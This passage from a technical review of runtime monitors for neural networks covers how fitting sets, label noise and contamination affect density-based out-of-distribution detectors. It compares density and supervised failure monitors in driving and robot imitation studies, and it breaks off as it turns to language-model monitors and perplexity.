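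Henzinger and colleagues had already left out misclassified examples in the boxes paper. They remark in a footnote that this is not crucial for detecting novel classes, but that it reduced missed detections in their experiments. Cheng and colleagues also stored only the activation patterns of correctly classified examples.

Guérin and colleagues tested the refit only on boxes, which are unusually sensitive to extremes. The effect should be much smaller for a Gaussian. If 0.25% of the examples lie five standard deviations out in one direction, they widen the estimated spread in that direction by about 3%. Leaving out errors takes almost no extra work, so it is a sensible default, but there is little evidence of a large benefit.

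### How many examples are enough

Monitors often work with far fewer examples than the very large fitting sets that theory requires. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) refitted four monitors to random subsets of CIFAR-10 without changing the network. The table gives the AUROC averaged over six out-of-distribution datasets.

| Monitor | 50,000 images | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
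|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM (features and class scores) | 0.919 | 0.917 | 0.887 | 0.764 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.889 | 0.082 |
| NAC (how often each neuron's state occurs) | 0.871 | 0.897 | 0.931 | 0.893 |
| KAN (the paper's own method) | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.939 | 0.932 |

A tenth of the data was enough for every monitor. NAC did best with 500 images and got worse with more. Removing 99.9% of the examples barely affected the performance of the KAN detector, which trains a small network on the features and checks which local parts of that network the familiar data changed.

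The nearest-neighbour monitor's score of 0.082 is so far below chance that it probably reflects a setting rather than a lack of data. This monitor measures the distance to the k-th closest stored example, and a usual choice for CIFAR-10 is k = 50. With only 50 stored images, the 50th closest is the farthest one. A familiar image lies within its own class but far from some other class, while a strange image often lies between the classes, so familiar images tend to get the larger distances and the ranking reverses.

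*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoided this by reducing k along with the data. On ImageNet, storing a random 1% of the feature vectors, about ten images per class, gave an AUROC of 0.846, compared with 0.844 for the full set. With 2,048 four-byte numbers per vector, this cuts the memory from about 10 gigabytes to 100 megabytes. The time per image, including running the network, fell from 10.3 to 7.0 milliseconds.

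A kernel density estimate needed a larger share of the training data. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (2021) tested one on handwritten digits with 100 separately trained copies of a network, and detection stayed good with half of the training set. With all the data, the AUROC for detecting adversarial examples ranged from 0.882 to 0.963 across the copies, which differed only through randomness in training.

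In these experiments, the network was trained on the full dataset, and only the monitor was fitted to fewer examples. The results therefore don't show that a project with only 500 images in total can build a good monitor. Boxes also need more examples. Henzinger and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 traffic signs per class was not enough for the boxes to stabilize, so they used coarser clusters and enlarged every box by 10%.

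The total can hide a shortage in one class. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured how much a score would change if the engineer had happened to collect different examples. They redrew the fitting set 200 times with replacement, and recorded the standard deviation of a simple score based on the distance to the nearest class mean. For most inputs it came close to

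σ / √n,

where n is the number of examples in the nearest class and σ is the spread of that class in the direction of the input. One of their datasets has seven types of skin lesion, with between 80 and 4,693 examples each. For equal spreads, the score is therefore nearly eight times less stable near the rarest type than near the commonest. When Lee and Kang put the average count into the formula instead of each class's own, the share of the variation it explained fell from 92% to 28%.

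An unstable score matters most near the threshold. If a score is two of these standard deviations above the threshold, a different fitting set would reverse the verdict about 2% of the time. Fitting the monitor to four times as many examples halves the instability, but it does not make the novelty score a measure of its own reliability. Lee and Kang found that the inputs with the largest distances usually had the most reproducible scores.

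Having no examples of a class at all is even worse. *SAGE* (2026) suggests this from a related task, cleaning deliberately corrupted training data with the help of a small trusted set. With 22 trusted images for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, most inputs had no trusted image of their own class, and accuracy was 52%. With 200 images it was 74%, but with 500 it fell to 69%.

### Wrong labels

Wrong labels are especially harmful to a monitor that checks whether features fit the predicted class. In the one-feature example, class A is centred on −2 and class B on 2, both with a spread of 1. Suppose 10% of the examples labelled B really belong to A. The fitted centre of B moves to 1.6 and its spread grows to 1.56. If the network assigns an input at −2 to B, the input is now 2.3 spreads from B's centre instead of 4, and the monitor may well accept the error. A monitor that uses the nearest class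 would miss this error even with correct labels, so wrong labels harm it less.

*A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) tested 20 monitors on 396 image classifiers, most of them trained with some wrong labels. Some of the label errors were real mistakes by crowd workers. When 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than 5 percentage points. The best result for the Mahalanobis distance was 0.961 with clean labels and between 0.867 and 0.924 with the crowd workers' labels, but it did not fall steadily as the error rate rose from 9% to 40%. In these experiments, the wrong labels damaged the network as well as the monitor.

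Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also kept the network fixed and fitted the monitors that use labels to either the large, partly mislabelled training set or a small validation set with clean labels. Both Mahalanobis scores they compared did better with the large set, while a monitor that records the range of correlations between features did slightly better with the clean one. They conclude that a larger set is often better than a cleaner one, even when more than 30% of its labels are wrong.

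The experiments support only a narrow version of that conclusion. For the CIFAR datasets, they compared fitting on 50,000 images with fitting on 1,000 clean ones, which for CIFAR-100 is ten per class. The Mahalanobis scores also use the nearest class rather than the predicted one, so a monitor based on the predicted class may not tolerate wrong labels as well.

Leaving out misclassified examples also removes many mislabelled ones, because the network's prediction usually differs from a wrong label. This fails if the network has memorised the wrong labels, which large networks tend to do late in training.

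Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also found that most monitors could hardly distinguish misclassified familiar images from foreign ones. For softmax confidence, the median AUROC between the two groups was about 0.5. They treat this as a weakness, though they ask at the end whether a monitor should accept familiar images that the network misclassifies. By the standard of Guérin and colleagues, it should reject them, so high scores for both groups are correct.

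### Anomalies inside the fitting set

Data from real operation may already contain some of the cases that the monitor should catch. The effect depends on the density model. One anomaly is enough to stretch a box so that it accepts everything between the anomaly and the ordinary cases, whereas a nearest-neighbour monitor accepts anomalies only if the data contain k similar ones.

A fitted Gaussian becomes gradually less able to separate anomalies from ordinary values as the share of anomalies in the fitting set grows. Suppose ordinary values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every anomaly has the value 7. The anomalies are then 7 standard deviations from the mean of a Gaussian fitted only to ordinary values. This distance falls to 5.7 if anomalies make up 1% of the fitting set and to 2.7 if they make up 10%, mainly because they widen the Gaussian. If identical anomalies make up a share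 s of the fitting set, they can never be more than √((1 − s)/s) standard deviations from the fitted mean, however extreme their value. This limit is 3 when s is 10%.

Even then, the anomalies score higher than nearly all ordinary cases, so a threshold set on a clean calibration set would catch them. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the contaminated set would miss them all, because anomalies fill the top 10% of that set. If an engineer can inspect only one dataset by hand, it should be the calibration set.

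One possible remedy for anomalies in the fitting data is to discard the most unusual examples first. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* tested this on digits, with a monitor that compares distances to individual stored examples. Keeping the least surprising third lowered the AUROC against adversarial examples by less than 2%, while keeping a random third lowered it by less than 1%. Random choice was also slightly better on corrupted images. The digits are unusually clean, so there was little to gain from removing anomalies, but the experiment does show a drawback, since filtering also discards rare but genuine examples. Leaving out the network's errors is more selective. If those errors are the anomalies to be found, the refit by Guérin and colleagues was a small test of contamination.

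### Training images look tighter than new ones

A density model gives lower novelty scores to the examples it was fitted to than to new ones. When those examples were also used to train the network, the difference has a second cause. Training keeps pushing the network's confidence up even after it classifies an image correctly, and this continues to pull the features of the training images, but not those of new images, towards the centre of their class. Researchers call the end state of this process neural collapse.

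*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between them. Training features collapsed in many settings, but test features did not. Larger training sets weakened the collapse on training images and strengthened it on test images, so the gap narrows with more data. The gap also depends on the task. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites a ratio of about 1 to 10,000 for handwritten digits and more than 1 for a difficult subset of ImageNet.

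A threshold set on training images can flag too many new images. If new images spread twice as widely as training images along one feature, a threshold that excludes 5% of the training images flags about a third of the new ones. If training features are tighter than those of new images by the same factor in every class and direction, the ranking of inputs does not change, and setting the threshold on unseen images fully corrects the error. If some directions tighten more than others, the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions too much weight, and only fitting the monitor to unseen images would correct that.

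According to *MahaVar*, engineers commonly take the class means from the training set and use a validation set only to set the threshold. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) also uses validation images that the network never trained on to learn how quickly to shift from the network's prediction to a cautious default as the Mahalanobis distance grows. It needs no out-of-distribution examples, because ordinary validation images already differ in their distance and in how well the network predicts them.

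Henzinger and colleagues extended their boxes to cover unseen data, the test images of the known classes. False warnings disappeared, and the detection of novel classes often barely changed. False warnings were bound to disappear, because they measured them on the same test images, and a box never rejects an example used to build it. The detection result is more useful, since the larger boxes could easily have contained the novel inputs as well.

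In the comparison by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, by contrast, Mahalanobis scores did better when fitted to training images than to unseen ones, but the unseen set was up to 50 times smaller. A fair test would use the same number of images of each kind, with equally good labels. Until an engineer has enough unseen data for such a test, it seems best to fit the monitor to the training images and save the unseen ones for calibration.

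### Adding examples of strange inputs

Engineers often have a few strange inputs they can use to tune the monitor or retrain the network, but the monitor may then learn to recognise little beyond those examples. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, point out that the outliers used in development may differ from those met in service, so testing on the same kind of outlier gives optimistic results. They propose three datasets: a familiar one, a foreign one for development, and a different foreign one for the test.

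The benefit can be small under such conditions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used six ImageNet classes to choose the constant by which ODIN divides the class scores, then tested on other classes and datasets. On networks trained with wrong labels, the improvement over plain softmax confidence was statistically detectable but too small to matter in practice. Li and colleagues found the same limit with their extra class for unfamiliar objects, which covered bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

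Retraining the network on outliers can also backfire. *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) simulated how features move when training demands low confidence on outliers. The outliers drifted into the space between the familiar classes, and some that started far away ended up among familiar features. The network then had to give opposite answers for nearly identical features. This is especially bad for a density monitor, because outliers that were easy to detect have moved to where the density is high.

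Strange examples are most useful for choosing between finished monitors and for estimating missed detections. Engineers who tune a monitor on them should reserve whole kinds of strange input for the final test, because a random sample of the kinds used in tuning would not show whether the monitor misses other kinds.

### What to record about the fitting set

A builder should keep a record of the fitting set that lets someone else judge what the monitor will treat as normal.

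- **Operating conditions.** List the weather, lighting, places and sensors that the data cover, with the number of examples for each condition and class. A total is not enough, since the stability of a score depends on the count in the class concerned. Note which drive or scene each example came from, so that near-copies do not end up on both sides of a test. If the team removed data outside the intended conditions, as Dario and colleagues did with their landing images, the limits belong in the record too.
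- **Labels.** State who or what assigned them and how often they are wrong. Checking 300 random examples and finding no mistakes supports an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence.
- **Correctness.** Name the version of the network, the rule for calling an output correct, and the number of examples left out under that rule. A retrained network makes different errors, so the filter has to run again. Break the removed examples down by condition. If most of them show night scenes, the monitor will tend to flag night scenes, and the operator should know before deployment how often the fallback will take over after dark.
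- **Source.** Mark which examples trained the network, which only fitted the monitor and which set the threshold. Any strange inputs that influenced a design choice need a mark as well, because they can no longer serve as evidence that the monitor detects the unexpected.

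## Tests against actual errors in driving and robotics

Recorded drives and robot runs allow a more direct test than image benchmarks, because engineers can measure how wrong the network was. They can compare a predicted lane map with the true one, a planned path with the path a human driver took, and the end of a robot's run with its goal. The monitor then has to rank cases by their errors rather than their source, as Guérin and colleagues recommend.

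### An audit of two driving networks

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, September 2026) is the most thorough test in driving. It monitored two trained networks without changing them. LaneSegNet maps nearby lanes from seven cameras, and VAD plans the car's path for the next three seconds. Both convert camera images into a bird's-eye view, a grid of features as if seen from above.

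The team built the density monitors by standardizing the features, reducing them to 128 numbers with principal component analysis and fitting a Gaussian mixture of 32 or 64 clusters with diagonal covariances. They fitted each mixture to 90% of the training recordings and used the other 10% to choose the threshold that best separated failures from successes. All frames from one scene or recording stayed on the same side of the split. Choosing the threshold this way required some recorded errors, but the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

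A lane map counted as a failure if the matched lanes were on average more than 0.5 metres from the true ones. The supervised monitors are small networks that learned to predict these failures from the training recordings. The table gives the AUROC on 4,439 validation frames.

| Type of monitor | What it reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Image features, averaged over each whole picture | 0.636 |
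| Density | Image features from the lower half of each picture | 0.679 |
| Density | Bird's-eye-view features, averaged in four quarters | 0.729 |
| Supervised | Image features from the lower half of each picture | 0.753 |
| Supervised | Bird's-eye-view features, averaged in four quarters | 0.773 |
| Supervised | Both of these | 0.780 |
| Supervised | Geometry of the predicted lanes | 0.809 |
| Supervised | 167 summary numbers for the predicted lanes | 0.825 |
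| Supervised | The 167 numbers and both kinds of features | 0.811 |

Maps tended to be worse when features were unusual. The best density monitor flagged 15.9% of the frames, and their average error was 0.66 metres, compared with 0.47 metres for the rest. Supervision on the same features raised the AUROC by 0.044 for the bird's-eye view and 0.074 for the images. The best monitor overall used properties of the predicted lanes rather than the network's internal features. These properties included the lanes' confidence, curvature, smoothness and width, and whether two lanes nearly coincided.

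Adding features to this monitor changed the AUROC by −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to 0.008. When Advani and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random starts, the change was +0.006, with an interval from −0.016 to 0.027. Combining the two monitors' final scores instead raised the AUROC by 0.007. A small gain is therefore possible, but one above 0.03 is unlikely. After rejecting the riskiest 20% of frames, 32.9% of the remaining maps were failures with the output monitor and 32.8% with the combined scores, a negligible difference in practice.

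The density monitors detected planning failures at or near chance level. A plan counted as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path, or if it led to a collision that the human's path avoided. Plans failed in 31.4% of 5,119 frames. The AUROC was 0.500 for a density on front-camera features and 0.526 for one on bird's-eye-view features. A supervised monitor that used the vehicle's state, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path reached 0.900.

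A supervised monitor of VAD's planning features, the 512 numbers from which it computes the path, scored 0.844. The planned path with the command scored 0.815, and the vehicle's state with the command scored 0.753. Only the combination of state, path and command beat the features. Comparing the features with just one of the weaker baselines would have reversed the audit's conclusion and suggested that a monitor needs access to the network's internals.

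The planned path helps define the error, so a monitor that reads the path has an advantage. The audit therefore repeated the test with other definitions of failure.

| Failure | Planning features | State, path and command | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 m from the human's path on average, or a collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| More than 2 m from the human's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
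| More than 1 m to the side after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Touching the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The last two rows are the fairest test, because the output monitor had no information about other road users or the road's edge, which should have given the feature monitor an advantage. The feature monitor did no better than the output monitor on the first of these rows and worse on the second.

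Some of the high scores are misleading because the monitors had mostly learned to recognise turns. Heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so the driving command alone predicted them with an AUROC of 0.795. Among sharply curved paths, where most of these errors occur, every monitor was close to chance. The problem is milder for sideways errors, for which the best AUROC on sharply curved paths was about 0.70.

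### What the audit leaves open

Outputs beat features even though LaneSegNet computes its lanes from its features, so the complete features must contain all the information in the lanes. However, the audit averaged the features over large areas and then kept the directions with the most variance, which need not be the ones that affect the lanes. The 167 summary numbers present the relevant information in a form that a small network can use. Advani and colleagues accept that a more powerful monitor might get more out of the features.

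The planning test also disadvantages density monitors more than it appears to. The audit gives no density score for VAD's planning features and no supervised score for its image or bird's-eye-view features. The comparison of 0.526 with 0.844 therefore changes both the method, from density to supervision, and the features, from scene to planning. Both density monitors in this test used features averaged over the whole scene, a kind of summary that gave the worst result for lanes.

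For monitors that model a joint density, the main gap is that the team fitted every density in the audit to features alone, and none to outputs or to features and outputs together. These scores would not detect an unusual pairing, such as a sharp turn planned at high speed. A joint density would be easy to test, because the vehicle's state, path and command amount to only 24 numbers. A single Gaussian over them has 324 parameters and would need no examples of failure.

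The definitions of failure have limits too. The lane test excludes frames in which no predicted lane matched a true one, and it does not count missing or invented lanes, so it leaves out some of the worst errors. The planning test is open-loop, meaning the car in the recording follows the human driver whatever the network plans. A plan that differs from the human's may still be safe. Three seconds ahead, 79% of the plans were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human's position, which often just means driving a little faster or slower. The audit also covers only two networks, and others may behave differently.

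### Novel scenes and large errors are different targets

Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) compared a density model with a supervised error predictor on the same features in an earlier driving study, *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*. They used a network that predicts where vehicles and pedestrians will be over the next five seconds and describes each road user with 128 features. They fitted a Gaussian mixture with six clusters to these features and trained a second, small network to predict the size of the first network's error from them.

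The training data came from dry days in Moscow. About a quarter of the test scenes came from rain, snow or other cities, including Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. The first test was to recognise these shifted scenes. The second was to rank all scenes by error. The researchers discarded scenes from the highest score to the lowest and plotted the average error of the rest. A smaller area under this curve means a better ranking.

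| Score | AUROC for shifted scenes | Area when ranking errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture on features | 0.568 | 0.440 |
| Supervised error prediction from features | 0.523 | 0.232 |
| Spread of the network's predicted paths | 0.503 | 0.244 |
| Random order | 0.5 | 0.536 |
| Perfect order | – | 0.190 |

The density recognised shifted scenes better than the other methods did, but only slightly better than guessing. Wiederer and colleagues had also chosen its number of clusters by how well it recognised shifted scenes in a development set. At ranking errors, the density closed 28% of the gap between a random order and a perfect one, while supervised prediction closed 88%.

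Detecting shifted scenes and detecting large errors are different targets because shifted scenes were not much harder for this network. Its average error was 1.03 metres in familiar scenes and 1.23 metres in shifted ones, so even a perfect detector of shifted scenes would have missed most of the large errors. Many large errors occur in familiar but ambiguous situations, such as when a car may either turn or go straight.

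The third row supports the audit's main finding. The spread of the predicted paths is part of the network's ordinary output, and it closed 84% of the gap without a separate model. Wiederer and colleagues recommend using the density and the error prediction side by side. Together they add only 0.14 milliseconds, or about 5%, to the running time.

### Robot detectors fitted only to successful runs

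Many robots now learn tasks by imitating human demonstrations. The trained network, called a policy, takes camera images and the positions of the robot's joints as input and outputs a short sequence of movements. Demonstrations nearly always show success, so they are natural data for fitting a density monitor.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built the detector FAIL-Detect on this principle at the Toyota Research Institute. They compared nine scores, none of which needs examples of failure. The observations consist of joint positions and image features from the policy's own encoder, so most of the scores read internal features.

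| Score | Reads | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| lopO | Observations | Density from a normalizing flow |
| logpZO | Observations | Distance from the centre after the flow's transformation |
| CFM | Observations | How sharply the flow's path bends |
| NatPN | Observations | Uncertainty about which cluster an observation belongs to |
| PCA-kmeans | Observations | Distance to the nearest of 64 cluster centres |
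| RND | Observations and actions | Error of a network trained to imitate a random network |
| DER | Observations and actions | Uncertainty in predicting actions from observations |
| SPARC | Actions | Smoothness of the planned movement |
| STAC | Actions | Disagreement between successive plans |

None of these is a joint density of observations and actions. RND comes closest. It trains one network to reproduce the output of another network with random weights, using only observation-action pairs from successful runs, and the trained network tends to fail on unfamiliar pairs. DER models how actions depend on observations, which corresponds to one factor of the joint density. Where a score could have used several inputs, Xu and colleagues kept the combination that worked best, but their ablations do not cover the combinations they rejected.

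The new score, logpZO, uses only the squared distance from the centre of the Gaussian. Unlike lopO, it leaves out the part of the flow's density that corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes values. In the earlier example of a positive feature whose logarithm is Gaussian, lopO would give 7.39 a much higher score than 0.135, while logpZO would score them the same.

logpZO nevertheless worked better. The team expected this because the correction is hard to estimate when there are hundreds or thousands of numbers. Le Lan and Dinh's argument suggests another reason, which is that the exact density in the original coordinates has no special claim to identify unusual cases.

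The monitor flags a run as a failure if its score ever exceeds a threshold that changes over the course of the task. The team set this threshold from the largest deviation in each successful calibration run, so each run counts once, however many time steps it has. They aimed for a threshold that would flag 5% of successful runs.

Across four simulated tasks, each with and without a sudden camera shift, logpZO was among the three most accurate scores in 11 of 16 comparisons and RND in 10. logpZO came first in 9 or 10 (the paper gives both figures) and RND in 2. RND also takes the actions as input, but this gave it no clear advantage, though the two scores differ in more than their inputs. With the best score for each task, balanced accuracy (the mean of the detection rate and the acceptance rate for successful runs) averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. A detector that catches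 57% of failures and flags 5% of successes would also have a balanced accuracy of 76%. These averages are optimistic because the researchers chose the best score after seeing the results.

The real robots had to fold a towel and wipe up a spill. The team had few successful runs for calibration and set the width of the threshold band using 12 to 23 runs. A conformal threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 19, so the stated guarantee could not hold in several settings.

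Tests with changed starting conditions gave the clearest evidence that unusual situations do not always lead to failure. The folding task began with a crumpled towel, although most towels in the training data were flat, and the wiping task used a green towel after training on only white and grey ones. The robots still succeeded in 52% to 76% of runs, but with thresholds set under ordinary conditions, most scores flagged nearly every run in some of these tests. Xu and colleagues note that many of the successful runs were slow or jerky and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. They propose recalibrating on successful runs in the new conditions, but an operator who meets a new situation for the first time has no such runs.

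Density scores still did much better here than in the planning audit, probably in part because a robot's mistakes change its later inputs. When a gripper dropped a part, the next images differed from those of any successful run, and logpZO rose sharply. In an open-loop driving test, a bad plan doesn't change the recorded scene. But such a score may detect a failure only after it has begun.

### Harmless anomalies

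Some unusual events don't affect the task. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents BotFails, a dataset that labels anomalies and failures separately. A spilled cup counts as both, but a person walking past in the background is only an anomaly. The dataset covers ten tasks, from setting a table to sorting screws. People controlled the robot remotely, so its failures are not those of a trained policy, but the team also tested a policy trained to solder.

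The monitor FIDeL stores the mean and standard deviation of each image feature at each place and moment in the demonstrations. It measures how far new features lie from the best-matching moment, much like the designs with one Gaussian per neuron. The table gives the AUROC for detecting anomalies of any kind.

| Score | BotFails | Soldering |
|---|---|---|
| FIDeL | 0.705 | 0.867 |
| logpZO | 0.652 | 0.826 |
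| lopO | 0.583 | 0.762 |

These results confirm that logpZO outperforms lopO, and show that simple Gaussian statistics can beat both flows. But when Rolland and colleagues counted harmless anomalies as normal, FIDeL's acceptance rate for normal soldering frames dropped by 23%. The monitor had not changed, so the drop reflects how often it flagged harmless anomalies, which are correct anomaly detections but false alarms about failure.

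To recover some of the loss, a second model that interprets pictures and text reviewed each flagged image, together with a matching image from a demonstration and a description of the task. With this filter, the system caught 85.8% of failures and accepted 74.8% of the other frames. The second model adds knowledge of what matters for the task, which a density fitted to demonstrations lacks. It also takes considerable computing, so frequent false alarms would slow the system.

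### A density or a prediction

A monitor can also learn what normally happens next and flag large prediction errors. In October 2026 the FIDeL team compared this approach with a density model in *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026). Their system tracks the objects in a scene and describes their positions, speeds and distances from one another. A network then combines several recent moments into a list of features. One version uses the features to predict where the objects will go, and the other fits a normalizing flow to the features. Both learn only from successful demonstrations.

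The table gives averages over five random starts, in per cent. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Task and score | Failures caught | Normal moments accepted | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste sorting, prediction | 81.8 | 79.9 | 49.7 ± 4.0 |
| Waste sorting, flow | 70.2 | 80.3 | 48.6 ± 6.7 |
| Table setting, prediction | 83.6 | 92.4 | 80.0 ± 7.3 |
| Table setting, flow | 87.2 | 90.4 | 78.2 ± 11.7 |

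Rolland and colleagues conclude that prediction matches or outperforms the density and is more stable. Its average precision does have smaller standard deviations. Its advantage in accuracy is limited to one threshold in waste sorting, where it caught more failures with about the same number of false alarms. In average precision, which covers all thresholds, the two methods differ by less than two points on both tasks, well within the variation between random starts.

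The choice of what to describe mattered far more. On the same two tasks, logpZO, lopO and the other existing detectors averaged no more than 0.35 in average precision, while the flow on object features averaged 0.63. An even simpler method, which requires no network training, did best at 0.81. It compares each object's track with those in the demonstrations and checks whether pairs of objects move together as usual. Adding the check on pairs helped most in table setting, where a cup can be in an ordinary place on the table but the wrong place relative to the plate. This is limited practical evidence for modelling combinations of values instead of each value separately.

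Using object tracks requires someone to list the relevant objects for each task, and the method cannot handle liquids or cloth. It records only the position of each object's centre, so it would not detect that a cup had been placed upside down.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) computes one score for each short window of observations and actions, and sets its threshold on successful runs. This score is closer to a joint density of inputs and outputs than anything in FAIL-Detect. A useful test would score the same windows with and without the actions.

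### The cost of recorded failures

Supervised monitors had the advantage in both driving studies, where errors take little extra work to label. A recording of traffic shows where every car went five seconds later, so Wiederer and colleagues could compute an error for each of their 388,406 training sequences. With labels this plentiful, a supervised monitor of the outputs is a better starting point for predicting errors than a density, and an engineer can then test whether adding features or a density improves it.

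To get labeled failures from a robot, someone has to let it fail and record the outcome. *ReAP* (2026) needs only one label per run. It assigns a risk of zero throughout a successful run and a risk that rises steadily from zero to one over a failed run, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. Recording can also be quick if the robot can reset the task by itself. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier project that collected about 2,000 runs this way in roughly two hours. They consider the method hard to scale, but two hours seems reasonable for a safe, repeatable task.

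*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) trained supervised monitors on at most 11 failures of one real-robot task and 14 of another, and got AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.60. With equally few runs in simulation, the median AUROC was between 0.86 and 1.00. The researchers attribute the difference to how little of each real failure was recorded. An operator stops a real robot when it starts to go wrong, so only about two seconds of each failed attempt came after the failure began.

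A supervised monitor may also miss failures unlike those it learned from. Xu and colleagues show six ways a single policy failed to place a square nut on a peg, including dropping it early, dropping it late and leaving it tilted. Failures that damage equipment or injure someone are the most important to detect, but nobody can collect them in large numbers. This is the strongest reason to keep a monitor that needs only successful runs, even where a supervised one performs better on average.

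Supervised robot monitors may not need internal features either. *ActProbe* (2026) predicts failures from the movement commands that a policy sends to the robot. On unseen tasks, its early detection of failures was more accurate than that of monitors that used internal or external features. This agrees with the driving audit, although ActProbe's supervised network also takes into account which task the robot is doing. The result does not rule out a benefit from modelling movements and features jointly.

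### Monitors that keep learning

Both kinds of monitor can become outdated when the lighting, the task or the policy changes. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) update a supervised monitor after every run. They studied policies that follow written instructions, and compared their method with a Mahalanobis distance to successful runs, which uses no data from failed runs.

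Their monitor is a small network that reads the policy's internal features. After deployment, only the weights of its last layer change. If y is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and z is the output of the layer before, the new weights θ minimise

Σ (weight of run) · (average of (y − θ·z)² over the run) + a‖θ − θ₀‖²,

apart from a small term for numerical stability. The weight of a run shrinks by 0.1% with each later run, so old conditions fade slowly. The last term keeps the weights close to their original values θ₀ until there are enough new outcomes to justify a change.

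The threshold moves only after successful runs, since an alarm can be false only then. For a target of 10% false alarms, it rises by 0.045 after a successful run with an alarm and falls by 0.005 after one without. These movements cancel out when one successful run in ten causes an alarm. The rule guarantees that the overall false-alarm rate is within 21/N of the target after N successful runs. That margin is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 runs but 21 points after 100, which is too wide to be of much use. The rule works for any bounded score, and the researchers also applied it to their density monitor.

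The simulation tests changed the lighting, colours, camera position or wear on the robot without warning. Failed runs in these simulations always last until the time limit, so a monitor could detect them from the length of the run alone. Jadhav and colleagues therefore scored each run only up to the length of the shortest successful one. The table is ordered by how often the policy failed under normal conditions.

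| Set of tasks | Failure rate | Mahalanobis distance | Supervised, fixed | Supervised, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 12% | 0.805 | 0.698 | 0.748 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 13% | 0.796 | 0.781 | 0.802 |
| Spatial, new starting positions | 17% | 0.756 | 0.719 | 0.752 |
| Spatial, used for design | 17% | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.750 |
| Spatial, retrained policy | 22% | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.656 |
| LIBERO-10 | 26% | 0.663 | 0.707 | 0.736 |

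The distance, which was trained without failures, beat the fixed supervised monitor on the four sets with the lowest failure rates and lost on the other two. The supervised monitor was trained on 140 runs collected before deployment. At these rates, those runs would include about 17 failures for LIBERO-Goal and 36 for LIBERO-10, so the monitor may have lost on the four sets because it had too few failures to learn from. The evidence for this is thin because the tasks differ in other ways and four of the six sets share the same basic tasks. A second supervised monitor with a published design also lost to the distance on four sets, but one of them was the set with a 22% failure rate.

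Updating improved the supervised monitor on every set except the one with the retrained policy. The updated monitor did clearly worse than the distance on LIBERO-Goal and clearly better on LIBERO-10. On LIBERO-Goal, the sum of the two scores beat the updated monitor by 0.040 but did not beat the distance alone. No monitor was best on every set, and the differences are large enough to justify testing both kinds on each new task.

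Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded real-robot runs of four policies, switching the task or the policy version partway through. After a switch, the fixed monitor's AUROC averaged 0.54 and the updated monitor's averaged 0.66. The two were level for the first ten runs, but by runs 21 to 30 the fixed monitor was at 0.51 and the updated one at 0.71. Before any switch, updating lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.56 because a few new outcomes added more noise than information. These real-robot comparisons do not include the Mahalanobis distance.

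In simulation, the false-alarm rate stayed between 8% and 9% overall, but rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and objects changed together. The method also relies on knowing the correct outcome of every run. When the researchers reversed 20% of the outcomes, the AUROC fell by up to 0.038 in simulation. If the monitor stopped the robot at an alarm, nobody would learn whether that run would have failed. In simulated replays where half of the alarms ended the run, the AUROC fell by at most 0.019.

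## Density monitors on language models

A towel-folding robot has a narrow job, so its successful runs can define what is normal. A general-purpose language model answers questions on almost any subject, and it learned from so much text that few inputs are clearly unlike its training data. The engineer therefore has to fit the monitor to a trusted sample, meaning ordinary uses in which they have reason to think the model behaved well.

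Text has no fixed list of classes, so a monitor can't fit one Gaussian to each class. A language model also computes separate features for every token, which is a word or part of a word. With 4,096 features per layer, a 500-token answer produces about two million numbers in each layer. Engineers usually average the features over the tokens or keep only the last token's features, which can depend on all the earlier tokens.

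The model does supply one factor of the joint density itself. This is p(y | x), the probability of the answer y given the prompt x, which the model computes one token at a time as it writes. Engineers usually convert it to perplexity,

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. A model that gives every token it writes a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity is the counterpart of softmax confidence, and it is just as unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

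### Summaries and translations

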